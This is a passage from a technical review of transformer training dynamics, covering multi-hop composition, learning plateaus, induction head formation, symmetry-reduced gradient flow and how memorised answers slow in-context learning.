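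The third experiment is a better test because it used a more ordinary model, a standard encoder (a transformer without a causal mask) with learned embeddings and feed-forward layers, trained with Adam. Each token contained only the value $\sigma_i(j)$, and a number at the start of the input specified how many hops to take. The model learned four-fold composition when trained on 100,000 examples of one-, two- and four-fold composition, but failed when trained on four-fold examples alone. This supports the claim about data, but comparing losses can't show whether the layers computed one, two and four hops in turn. Sanford and colleagues had also found k-hop lookup difficult to train without easier examples.

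### Absorbing a chain of thought into the layers

Intermediate steps can also come from a chain of thought, in which a model writes out partial results before its answer. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that a deep transformer can learn from such steps and then answer without them.

The task is parity. The input is $n$ random values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them. The input doesn't indicate which $k$. As with k-fold composition, a partial answer is useless, because the product of some of the relevant values is uncorrelated with the product of all of them. Gradient methods with limited precision can't learn parity from final answers alone using a polynomial number of examples and steps.

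The chain of thought breaks the product into a binary tree. For $k=4$, it gives the products of two pairs and then the product of those results. In the first stage, the model sees all the intermediate products and learns to predict each one from its two children. In each later stage, zeros replace another level of the tree, so the model has to compute that level internally. After $\log_2 k$ stages, it has to produce the answer from the original inputs in a single pass through its $\log_2 k$ layers.

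Each layer multiplies two $\pm1$ values by averaging them and applying a fixed function $\phi$. The average is $\pm1$ if the values are equal and 0 if they differ, so setting $\phi(\pm1)=1$ and $\phi(0)=-1$ gives the product. Attention therefore only has to select the right two children, and Huang and colleagues show that one gradient step per layer is enough to learn this. Their theorem requires slightly more than $n^2$ examples per stage, and its error bound shrinks faster than any inverse power of $n$.

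Several fixed parts make the proof possible:

- **Gates.** Each layer updates only the positions on its own level of the tree. Without this restriction, untrained attention would average many random signs to nearly zero, $\phi$ would turn almost every position into $-1$, and the resulting noise would drown out the useful gradient.
- **Quantized weights.** After each step, training rounds every attention weight to the nearest integer. Later updates to a finished layer are so small that they round to zero, which locks the layer in place.
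- **A special mask.** Each intermediate position can attend only to lower levels of the tree.

The model must learn which inputs matter, but where each level belongs is specified in advance. A four-layer version of this simplified model reached 100% accuracy with $n=30$ and $k=16$. Its loss jumped at each new stage and quickly fell again, and every layer attended to the two correct children.

Parity shows that intermediate answers can guide gradient descent to a deep solution. It isn't evidence that the extra layers are necessary, because one layer can represent the whole function. Applying the same schedule to language models would require dividing their reasoning into levels, and how to do that is much less obvious than it is for parity.

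### How much data trained models need

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) tested a less idealised setting in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" The training data contained every individual fact, but the test questions combined them in new ways, and the model had to answer without writing intermediate steps.

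The table gives the smallest tested number of questions at the target hop count that brought accuracy above 80%. For two-hop questions, 4,000 were enough with 250 people and 10 relations, and 20,000 were enough with 500 people and 20 relations. The last two columns exclude the additional easier questions.

| Task | Target questions only | Mixed with easier questions | Easier questions first |
|---|---|---|---|
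| 3-hop, 250 people | 20,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 4-hop, 250 people | 80,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 3-hop, 500 people | 200,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4-hop, 500 people | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential in $k$. They tested only three hop counts and a coarse set of data sizes, which isn't enough to establish the exact curve, but the increase is steep. The main cause was the number of possible relation combinations. When they allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the larger four-hop task needed just 20,000 questions.

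The results agree with Wang and colleagues that easier examples can make a hard composition learnable, but they agree less well with the mixture theorem. On the larger dataset, mixing in the easier questions didn't reduce the number of target questions needed at the tested sizes, while presenting the same easier questions first reduced it twentyfold for four hops. GPT-2 has no separate readout that assigns each hop count to a layer, which may be why the mixture didn't create an effective curriculum by itself.

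Training order also changed how the circuit formed. When the model trained only on four-hop questions, the layers responsible for the first three hops became important together, around step 17,000. Under the curriculum, the one-hop part appeared first and later stages built on it.

### Trained models often use a layer or more per hop

To test depth, Yao and colleagues trained shallower models on the smaller dataset, with enough questions for the 12-layer model to succeed:

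| Task | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-hop | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3-hop | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4-hop | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Accuracy passed 90% at three, four and five layers, which looks like one extra layer per hop. The range is too short to separate linear from logarithmic growth, because the formula $\lfloor\log_2k\rfloor+2$ gives three, three and four layers for the same hop counts.

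The internal evidence is clearer. Yao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the 12-layer model's activations and could recover every intermediate person at the last token. When they replaced activations with ones from questions that differed at a single hop, the first person in the chain mattered most in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later people in deeper layers. The trained model followed the chain one hop at a time, unlike the doubling circuit traced above, where the answering position never holds the three-hop item.

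They also prove a lower bound that grows linearly with $k$:

$$L\ge\frac{k}{8pdH},$$

where $d$ is the width and $H$ the number of heads per layer. It applies to some sets of relations and assumes that attention doesn't depend on the person in the question. The bound is too weak to explain the experiments. For a model as wide as GPT-2 at 16-bit precision, it doesn't require a second layer until $k$ exceeds about 1.2 million.

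Longer chains give a better comparison. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent-depth transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. They added each new hop count to the curriculum only after accuracy reached 95% on the current one. A four-layer block learned up to 13 hops with six repetitions and up to 16 with seven or eight. These models used nearly two layer applications per hop, while doubling would need only five or six layers for 16 hops. Ordinary transformers with 8 to 24 layers learned fewer hops than recurrent models of the same total depth.

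Reusing weights seems to help because the model has to learn the lookup rule only once. When Kohli and colleagues varied the number of repetitions during training, one model needed more than 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but fewer than 8,000 more for each additional hop up to 22. The layers after the first in the doubling construction also follow nearly the same rule, although each has separate weights.

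A likely reason for the greater depth is that these fact-based tasks store the links in the weights rather than in the context. In k-hop lookup and k-fold composition, the context has a position for every pointer, so different positions can work out different parts of the chain at the same time. When the links are in the weights, a model can skip two hops at once only if it has a way to apply a pair of relations to a person it hasn't identified yet. Kohli and colleagues' dataset has 200 entities and 10 relations, which makes 2,000 single facts, but a table of every two-relation combination would have 20,000 entries, and a table of every four-relation combination would have two million. The logarithmic constructions therefore don't directly predict how many layers such a model will use.

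A correct answer from a shallow model doesn't prove that it has learned a doubling circuit either. With an earlier version of their dataset, Kohli and colleagues saw models trained on up to 40 hops succeed at 80 hops. Tests on the activations showed that the models were mostly using the last few relations. Different starting entities could lead to the same entity, so the last few relations often determined the answer. Making every relation a permutation removed this shortcut, because different starting entities then always lead to different answers.

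Even two-hop questions can have a one-layer shortcut. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models on separate facts of the form $a\to b$ and $b\to c$, and added examples that map each intermediate item $b$ to itself. A one-layer model with uniform attention could then answer new questions from $a$ to $c$, because it had learned a direct association between them and didn't need to retrieve $b$ first. Its accuracy fell as the number of possible first relations rose from one to nine, and that of a standard GPT-2 model declined similarly.

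## Proofs of why learning pauses and then moves on

The convergence proofs so far mostly analyze training one part of the model at a time and describe the end result. They don't explain why ordinary training spends so long on a plateau before the next part forms. Other theoretical work studies the plateaus themselves, and much of it reduces to analyzing how gradient descent grows several numbers that affect the model's output only through their product.

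### Two numbers and a saddle

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and only their product affects the output. If the target is $s>0$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(s-ab)^2$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(s-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(s-ab).$$

At $a=b=0$ both rates are zero, although the loss is far from its minimum. Changing one weight alone does not change the loss. Increasing both lowers the loss, and moving them in opposite directions raises it, so the origin is a saddle.

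If both weights start at a small value $\varepsilon$, they stay equal. Their product $w=ab$ then follows $dw/dt=2w(s-w)$, which integrates to

$$w(t)=\frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2}-1\right)e^{-2st}},\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{1}{2s}\log\left(\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2}-1\right),$$

where $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which the product reaches half its target. For $s=1$, this takes 2.3 units of time from $\varepsilon=0.1$, 4.6 from $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 6.9 from $\varepsilon=0.001$. The rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes 2.2 units in all three cases. A smaller start lengthens the wait but not the rise, so the change looks more abrupt.

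When several such products have different targets, learning follows a staircase. Starting from $\varepsilon=0.01$, a product with target 1 is half learned at time 4.6 and a product with target 0.5 at time 8.5. In between, the model is close to another saddle, where it has learned the first product but not the second. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) derives the same curve for each component of a two-layer linear network.

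The wait gets much longer when more factors are multiplied together. In the three-number toy model of Singh and colleagues, equal weights $a$ follow $da/dt=a^2(1-a^3)$. If the weights start at $\varepsilon$, the wait is about $1/\varepsilon$, or 100 time units for $\varepsilon=0.01$. A composed circuit is a product of this kind, and so is a single attention head, because its value, key and query weights multiply each other.

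Such calculations are much harder for full networks. Researchers have proved that training moves from saddle to saddle in linear networks and in some two-layer nonlinear ones, but according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving that this happens throughout training in deeper networks is still an open problem.

### A plateau with a known length

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, calculate how long a two-layer transformer waits before it learns the matching step of an induction head. The input is a sequence of $L$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the model has two outputs. The first should equal $x_{L-2}$, scaled by $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. This is a fixed 4-gram rule, since it uses the last three tokens in the same way for every sequence. The second should equal what an induction head would return,

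$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\sum_s x_s\,\mathrm{softmax}_s\big(w_*^2\,x_L\,x_{s-1}\big),$$

where $w_*$ sets the target's matching strength.

The model has one head in the first layer, two in the second, and six trainable numbers, all starting at a small value $\sigma$. Training by gradient flow on the first layer alone turns it into a perfect previous-token head. Wang and colleagues then freeze it and train the second layer, which goes through four phases:

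1. **Partial learning.** Within a constant time, the 4-gram loss falls by at least 99%, while the in-context loss keeps at least 99% of its initial value.
2. **Plateau.** The matching strength grows exponentially, but it is still too small to affect the output much.
3. **Emergence.** The in-context loss falls to 1% of its plateau value.
4. **Convergence.** Both losses approach zero, the in-context loss exponentially and the 4-gram loss at a rate of at least $1/t$.

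For long sequences and small $\sigma$, the length of the plateau is of order

$$T_{\text{plateau}}=\Theta\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)^2\,L\,\log(1/\sigma)}{w_*^2}\right).$$

The logarithm arises for the same reason as in the two-number model. Matching depends on a query weight times a key weight, so it grows at a rate proportional to its own size. The 4-gram head uses a single weight to select its position, and that weight changes quickly from the start.

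The factor $(1+\alpha)^2L$ reflects a weak signal. The in-context target is an average of many independent numbers, so its initial loss is only of order $1/((1+\alpha)^2L)$, compared with $\alpha^2/(1+\alpha)^2$ for the 4-gram part. Doubling the sequence length makes the plateau last twice as long, as does reducing $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.0001. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 makes it last four times as long.

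The first layer has already finished learning during this plateau, so the delay doesn't come from two untrained layers having to start working together. Both second-layer heads use the first layer's output, the 4-gram head through its values and the induction head through its keys. The two targets also have separate outputs, so the 4-gram rule can't interfere with the in-context one. In a language model, memorised and in-context answers compete for the same prediction, and this analysis leaves out that competition.

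The theorem also gives the same order for the start and the end of the emergence phase, so by itself it doesn't show how sharp the drop is. The simulation, with $L=40$, $\alpha=1$ and $\sigma=0.01$, shows a distinct plateau and drop.

### Simple predictors as near-stationary points

On Markov chains, the plateaus that Edelman and colleagues observed were at the losses of simpler predictors, such as token counting. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why the gradient is so small there. They start from a formula for the gradient of the population loss:

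$$\nabla L(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big\langle p_\theta(x)-p_\tau(\cdot\mid x),\ \nabla\log p_\theta(x)\Big\rangle .$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the model's prediction for sequence $x$, and $p_\tau$ is the true distribution under that sequence's transition table. The left factor is the prediction error, and the right factor is how the prediction changes when the weights change slightly.

Suppose the effect of a small weight change on the model's output depends only on the table and the last $k-1$ tokens. If the model already predicts the correct probabilities given that information, its remaining errors average to zero and the gradient vanishes. Earlier tokens could correct these errors, but no small change in the weights would make the model use them.

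Varre and colleagues then construct weights that nearly satisfy this condition. The usual $n$-gram circuit has $n-1$ copying heads and one matching head. To turn it into a $k$-gram predictor, they set the value matrices of the unneeded heads to zero, along with the second-layer weights that would read those heads' output. Each switched-off connection is like the two-number saddle, because restoring either the copy or the weight that reads it does nothing while the other is still zero.

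At these weights, the size of the gradient is of order

$$\sqrt c\;\mathbb E\big\|p_\tau(\cdot\mid \text{last }k-1\text{ tokens})-\hat p_k\big\|^2+T\sqrt c\,e^{-c},$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the $k$-gram estimate from a context of length $T$, and $c$ is the scale of the attention weights. The gradient vanishes as $T$ and $c$ go to infinity together, which is why Varre and colleagues call the points near-stationary. They state that the first term falls exponentially with $T$. A squared sampling error normally falls only like $1/T$, but that would still be enough if $c$ grows in proportion to $T$.

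The theorem describes the loss landscape, so it doesn't show whether training comes near these points, how long it would stay, or which way it would leave. Varre and colleagues leave those questions to future work. Training also appears to visit only some of these points. Under further assumptions, a predictor that matches only the token two back is near-stationary too. If all transition tables are equally likely, that token is no less important than the previous one, so stationarity alone can't explain which one a model uses first.

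Their experiment is consistent with a path past these points. They trained the simplified model with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, on trigram sequences of 32 tokens. Both first-layer heads began with uniform attention and attended to the previous token on the bigram plateau. One head then moved to the token two back.

### Heads that start on the same position

Yüksel and colleagues found the same pattern in their single-layer task with three groups of earlier positions. At step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues call the first phase competitive and the later phase cooperative.

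Their theory simplifies the task to regression on independent, uncorrelated tokens, with one important position per group. Let $s_k^*$ mark the $k$-th important position, $V_k^*$ be the matrix that transforms its token, and $m_k$ be its strength. Head $k$ has attention pattern $s_k$ and value matrix $V_k$. Apart from a constant, the loss is

$$\frac12\Big\|\sum_k m_k\,V_k^*\otimes s_k^*-\sum_k V_k\otimes s_k\Big\|^2 .$$

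We can picture this as a stack of matrices, one for each position. The target stack has a nonzero matrix at each important position. Each head adds its value matrix at every position, scaled by its attention to that position. Training therefore becomes tensor factorization, the problem of writing such a stack as a sum of simple terms.

Yüksel and colleagues prove that $h$ exactly identical heads with suitable initial weights all move to the strongest position, and each learns the value matrix $(m_1/h)V_1^*$. Together the heads reproduce the strongest term and then stop, which explains why the symmetric run described earlier learned only one pattern. If the heads instead start within $\varepsilon$ of each other, their differences are at most $\varepsilon e^{ct}$ for a time of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so they can remain nearly identical for a long time.

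When one head shifts its attention away from the first position, the other heads change too. While the departing head still gives that position some attention, its new value matrix adds an unwanted term there. The remaining heads learn an opposite term that cancels it, and this correction fades as the departing head moves away. Yüksel and colleagues saw the same opposite alignment in a small transformer trained on the original task. Since the correction depends on how the heads interact, a proof that assumes each head trains separately would leave it out.

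They also prove that the departing head reaches the second position, but only from initial weights that already favour it enough for the loss to be lower than at the first saddle. The proof uses an approximation in which the other heads adjust much faster than the departing one. The theorems cover successive stretches of training rather than one complete path from random weights.

How clearly the stages separate depends on how much the groups differ in strength. When each group was 1.5 times as strong as the next, the loss had three distinct stages. At a ratio of 1.3, the stages overlapped. With equal strengths, there were only two stages, because the model learned one pattern first by chance and then the other two together. The model also reached fewer stages when the training set was smaller.

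All of this happens in one attention layer, where no head takes another's output as input, so even a series of loss drops in which different heads learn at different times is not evidence of composition. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a simplified attention model that similarly learns head by head, starting with the most prominent feature. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the link between head specialisation and movement between saddles is not fully established for realistic transformers, and many heads can each change gradually and still produce a sharp drop in the total loss.

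### Attention that focuses and then spreads out

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, include the embeddings, which most of these proofs keep fixed. They study a one-layer transformer on a Markov chain with one frequent token and several rare ones. The transition table is the same for every sequence, so the model can store it in its weights. All weight matrices start with random entries of size $\varepsilon$ and train together. The analysis approximates gradient flow near a series of critical points, where the gradient vanishes:

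1. **Condensation.** The embedding and output matrices each align with a single direction, determined by the token frequencies. This takes a time of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Attention hardly changes, because its gradient is zero to leading order.
2. **Focus.** The model reaches a saddle where it predicts the overall token frequencies. The only growing direction there is in the query and key matrices, and it makes every token attend more to the frequent one.
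3. **Dilution.** Stronger attention changes the embeddings in turn. The frequent token's embedding and those of the rare tokens move in opposite directions, which weakens the focus.
4. **A new direction.** If the rare tokens are all equally common, the model can get stuck at a point where the linear approximation offers no way out. A small difference $\delta$ in their frequencies creates an escape direction with a growth rate of order $\delta$, and the cycle can begin again.

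Chen and colleagues work out the last step for three tokens. In an experiment with four tokens, whose frequencies were 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, attention to the most frequent token increased between steps 350 and 550 and then weakened for the others. A similar cycle followed for the next token. When trained on WikiText and TinyStories, two collections of English text, the same simplified architecture also focused on common tokens, such as spaces, and then lost that focus.

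The cycle is another reason attention can change in stages, and it involves neither in-context learning nor a second layer. Holding embeddings fixed can hide this behaviour, because here the trained embeddings first drive attention towards frequent tokens and then partly undo the effect. Chen and colleagues leave interactions between heads and layers to later work.

### A transition in the amount of data

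In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study how much data a model needs before copying becomes the preferred solution, rather than how long training takes. Their model has one attention layer with one head, and must output the previous token at every position. They start from a prior over the weights and calculate which attention pattern is most probable after $P$ training sequences. The calculation reduces to two numbers: the strength of uniform attention and the strength of attention to the previous token.

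With softmax attention, the two patterns are separate minima of an effective loss. As $P$ increases, the copying minimum becomes the deeper one and the solution jumps to it, which physicists call a first-order phase transition. With five token types and sequences of length 25, the jump happened at about 300 training sequences. In general, the number of training sequences needed grows roughly as $L\log^2L$, where $L$ is the sequence length.

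In linear attention, which omits the softmax, uniform attention instead grows continuously from zero, and then copying gradually replaces it. The amount of data needed for copying grows like $L^{3/2}V^{1/2}$, where $V$ is the number of token types. Networks trained with Adam matched the predictions in both cases, although for linear attention Lavie and colleagues kept only the runs that reached the best minimum.

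These curves compare separate models trained on different amounts of data, so a jump between them doesn't show that a single model will pause and then improve suddenly during training. Lavie and colleagues argue that the first-order transition comes without warning signs, but their claim is about what happens as the amount of data increases. A single training run might still show gradual progress inside the model. The task also supplies the previous token as the correct answer, a label that the first layer of an induction head never receives.

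### Data, architecture or optimizer?

The data strongly influences which feature is learned first. In the work of Yüksel and colleagues, the strongest group of positions comes first, and making the groups equally strong removed part of the staircase without any change to the architecture or optimizer. In the focus-and-dilution cycle, the most frequent token comes first.

Architectural choices can change the relative speeds of learning even when they leave the set of possible solutions unchanged. For example, many proofs merge the query and key matrices into one. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that, in linear attention, merged and separate matrices can follow markedly different paths. The toy models suggest that this is because the number of factors being multiplied differs. A value weight times a merged weight has two factors,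 and the plateau lasts about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With separate query and key weights there are three factors, and the plateau lasts about $1/\varepsilon$. Starting from $\varepsilon=0.01$, the plateau lasts about 4.6 units of time with merged weights and 100 with separate ones. A proof that merges the matrices may therefore greatly underestimate how long the plateau lasts when they are separate.

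Changing the optimizer can eliminate the pauses. Muon, which DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, adjusts each update matrix so that all its nonzero singular values are approximately one, and the weights then change at about the same speed in weak and strong directions. Dragutinović and colleagues analyse an exact version without momentum, called spectral gradient descent, on one-layer linear attention. The model has to infer a linear function from examples in its context, and each head learns one direction of the input, with variance $\lambda_j$.

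Under gradient flow, head $j$ waits for a time of about $1/(\lambda_j^2\varepsilon_j)$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is its initial size. Under spectral flow its strength is

$$v_j(t)=\min\big(t,\ \lambda_j^{-1/3}\big)$$

when the context is very long. All heads start growing at once and at the same rate. For two directions with variances 2 and 1 and initial weights of 0.01, gradient flow waits for about 25 and 100 units of time. Spectral flow finishes both within one unit, at times 0.79 and 1.

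The proof assumes that the heads align with the input directions at the start. Small initial weights tend to produce that alignment under gradient flow but not under spectral flow, so the assumption is stronger for the spectral result. Simulations without this assumption still showed the heads learning together. This is good evidence that learning one head at a time is not a property of attention itself. However, Adam, like spectral flow, differs from plain gradient descent, and it still produced stages in the trigram experiment of Varre and colleagues.

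It is less clear whether Muon removes the stages in a composed circuit. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained a two-layer softmax transformer to continue number sequences that move around a cycle in fixed steps. With stochastic gradient descent, one head contributed more than the other, while with Muon the two contributed more equally. They compared the finished weights, so the result doesn't show when each head formed. Spectral updates speed up learning from a weak signal, but they can't create a signal where the gradient is exactly zero, as it is for the first layer of an induction head while the second layer attends uniformly.

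## Reducing training to a few variables: which circuit wins

The toy models of plateaus replace a transformer with two or three numbers, chosen to resemble the expected circuit. Such a reduction can be exact if the data is symmetric enough. The weights then stay within a small set of patterns throughout training, and we can follow several circuits as they grow at the same time.

### Why symmetric data keep the weights simple

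Suppose we rename every token according to a fixed permutation, and the renamed sequences are exactly as likely as the originals. Renaming the tokens has the same effect on the loss as a matching rearrangement $U$ of the weights, so $L(U\theta)=L(\theta)$ for every weight setting $\theta$. Since $U$ is orthogonal, differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla L(U\theta)=U\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

If the rearrangement leaves the weights unchanged, then $U\theta=\theta$ and the equation becomes $\nabla L(\theta)=U\nabla L(\theta)$. The gradient has the same symmetry as the weights, so the next step preserves that symmetry. The weights with this symmetry therefore form an invariant manifold, which is a set that training can't leave once it enters.

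A table of match scores between 16 interchangeable tokens has 256 entries, but symmetry forces all the diagonal entries to share one value and all the other entries to share another. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a softmax, so only the difference between these two values matters, and this one number is the matching strength. If the tokens instead come in eight fixed pairs, such as first names with their usual surnames, the score between partners can take a third value, which leaves two numbers.

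Identical heads stay identical for the same reason, but their symmetry comes from the architecture. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) defines architectural symmetries as changes to the weights that leave the output the same for every input.

Reducing training to a few variables can make a whole training run solvable. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reduces gradient descent to two numbers for a one-layer model that starts with zero weights and learns to find nearest neighbours. During training, one number grows without limit, the other falls without limit, and their ratio approaches −2.

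### Nineteen numbers, of which three grow

In 2025, Muşat and colleagues applied this argument to the induction head. In their label-recall task, the context contains $N$ item-label pairs. The items, labels and positions are random $D$-dimensional vectors, drawn anew for each sequence from a distribution that is unchanged by rotation. A fixed transformation maps each item's position vector to its label's position vector, so a head can learn to go from a label back to its item.

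The two-layer disentangled model has $28D^2$ weights, or 7,168 for $D=16$. If all of them start at zero and follow the population gradient, they stay in a 19-dimensional subspace, whatever the values of $D$ and $N$. In the experiments, only three of the 19 coordinates became large:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the query match the item that the first head has copied.
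- $\gamma$ sends the retrieved label to the output.

Together they form an induction head with the same three parts as in the clamping experiments. When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 coordinates at zero, the loss curve looked almost the same and fell slightly sooner. So on this task, the induction head can form without temporary structures elsewhere in the weights.

### A wait that grows with the square of the context

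With three coordinates, the loss has a closed form. Assume that all the vectors are orthogonal, that positions don't attend to themselves, and that the queried pair is always the last. The correct label gives its own item a share $q$ of its first-layer attention, and the query then gives that label $s$ times as much attention as any other position:

$$q=\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2},\qquad s=e^{\beta q},\qquad L=\gamma^2\,\frac{s^2+2N-1}{(s+2N-1)^2}-\frac{2\gamma s}{s+2N-1}+1 .$$

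Muşat and colleagues prove that, under gradient flow from zero, $\gamma$ (copying) reaches 1/2 first, after a time of order $N$. Then $\beta$ (matching) and finally $\alpha$ (looking back) reach 1/2, both after a time of order $N^2$. The three-step argument of Bietti and colleagues has the same order, but there it was part of the training schedule. Here all three coordinates train together, and the order follows from the equations.

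The equations become simple when the context is long. Once $\gamma$ has settled near 1,

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{e^{\alpha}}{2N^2},\qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx\beta\,\frac{d\beta}{dt},$$

so $\alpha\approx\beta^2/2$. Integrating puts $\beta$ at 1/2 after about $0.96N^2$ units of time and $\alpha$ at 1/2 after about $1.7N^2$. Each coordinate speeds up the other, and both run away at about $2.5N^2$.

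Under the theorem's definition, the induction head is present once all three coordinates exceed 1/2, long before the model predicts well. With 16 pairs, the query then gives the correct label 3.3% of its attention, compared with 3.1% before training. The quadratic scaling still holds under a stricter definition, because the runaway also happens after a time proportional to $N^2$.

Pretraining on real text seems at first to contradict the bound. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size $B$ (sequences per update) and the context length $C$. The number of updates before induction heads appeared was close to

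$$\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}} .$$

The formula held for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. When the context length doubles, induction heads form after about 35% fewer updates but about 30% more training tokens.

The two results measure different effects of length. In language modelling, a longer context adds predictions to every update and contains more repeated word pairs, both of which help. In the task behind the bound, each sequence has one prediction, so a longer context only adds distractors. Aoyama and colleagues give the same explanation for a similar conflict with another recall task. The quadratic bound therefore describes how much harder the search becomes as the context grows, but it is a poor guide to when a language model will form induction heads.

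### From 19 to 28 coordinates

The 2025 task uses fresh random vectors in every sequence, so the model can't memorise anything about them. In 2026 Musat and colleagues extended the argument to all block-list tasks, including in-context n-grams and k-hop lookup. They also added common tokens, which the model can memorise because each usually appears with a fixed partner. Rare tokens still get a new embedding in each sequence.

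Their gradient confinement theorem says that if a model's weights are combinations of certain basic patterns, its population gradient is a combination of the same patterns. Gradient descent therefore never introduces a new kind of pattern. The theorem makes three assumptions about the data:

- Any pair of partners can swap places with any other pair without changing the distribution.
- Each block has a random positional offset, so only positions within a block carry usable information about each other.
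- The fresh embeddings of rare tokens have the same mean and spread as those of common tokens.

It also assumes that the embeddings are fixed and orthogonal, that each head's query and key matrices are merged into one, and that each head's value map is fixed and writes to its own part of the residual stream.

Each pattern is an elementary action. In blocks of two tokens, a first-layer head can attend to the same token, the token's partner, the same position or the previous position. A second-layer head can do any of these too. For both its queries and its keys, it can use either the original embeddings or the first head's output.

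| Part of the model | Fresh vectors only (2025) | With memorisable partners (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 3 | 4 |
| Second attention layer | 3 × 4 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Output | 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Total | 19 | 28 |

Longer blocks add patterns for looking further back, and deeper models add more combinations of earlier outputs. The count rises to 100 for three layers with one head each and to 1,428 for five. That many patterns are still useful for finding circuits in trained weights, but nobody could solve the equations by hand.

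Of the 28 coordinates in the two-layer model, four grew appreciably. Three are the induction head's $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The fourth, $\delta$, maps the current token directly to its usual partner. It represents in-weights learning, where the model answers from associations stored in its weights instead of from the context.

Musat and colleagues checked these roles by deleting coordinates from a model trained with 90% rare tokens. With only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ left, accuracy on queries that needed the context was 75%, against 77% for the full model. Also deleting any one of these three reduced accuracy to 5% or less. With only $\delta$ left, accuracy was 99% on queries that needed memory and 1% on those that needed the context.

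### Staying on the manifold and getting there

The theorem covers only weights that start on the manifold. Ordinary random weights start off it, and Musat and colleagues do not prove that training moves them towards it. This gap matters because training can also move nearby weights away from an invariant manifold, as it does when a tiny difference between two nearly identical heads grows.

The evidence for attraction is experimental. In the two-layer runs, the weights aligned with the manifold during training. Muşat and colleagues also trained a more standard attention-only transformer with learned embeddings and value matrices, using AdamW, which the theorem doesn't cover. One pattern dominated in each of the two attention layers and the output, and together these patterns formed an induction head. Both tests used small models and clean artificial data.

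Fixing the embeddings and value maps is a separate restriction. It rules out, for example, the focus-and-dilution cycle, which depends on trainable embeddings. Musat and colleagues outline an extension to learned value maps, which they call a sketch, and their extension to feed-forward layers builds on it.

### How a memorised answer slows the induction head

In the two-layer experiment, $\delta$ was nearly complete before the induction head had developed much. $\delta$ needs only one coordinate, while the induction head needs three that depend on one another. Once the model has memorised the usual partners, many training examples no longer train it to use the context.

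Two frequencies determine how much signal remains. The first, $f_r$, is the probability that the queried token is rare. The second, $f_v$, is the probability that a common token has an unusual partner in the current context, as when "Haven" rather than "York" follows "New" in a document about Connecticut.

The gradient along the induction head's direction is

$$(p-y)^\top J,$$

where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities, $y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, and $J$ is the change in each token's score when the induction head gets slightly stronger. The memorised association raises the score of the usual partner but doesn't affect $J$. It can therefore change the gradient only through the prediction error $p-y$, which leaves three cases. The last column gives their shares when $f_r=f_v=0.1$.

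| Queried token | Memorised answer | Gradient left for the induction head | Share of data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | None | All of it | $f_r$ | 0.10 |
| Common, usual partner | Right | Almost none | $(1-f_r)(1-f_v)$ | 0.81 |
| Common, unusual partner | Wrong | Nearly all of it | $(1-f_r)f_v$ | 0.09 |

In the last case, the model confidently predicts the usual partner and is wrong. The extra error is in that token's score, which the induction head can't change if the token isn't in the context. The correct token's probability stays near zero, so the gradient pushes it up about as strongly as before.

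Adding the first and third shares gives the factor by which the gradient shrinks:

$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v = 0.1+0.9\times0.1=0.19 .$$

Memorisation removes 81% of the signal. If this reduction applied throughout training, the induction head would take about 5.3 times as long to form. If both frequencies were zero, the head would get no signal.

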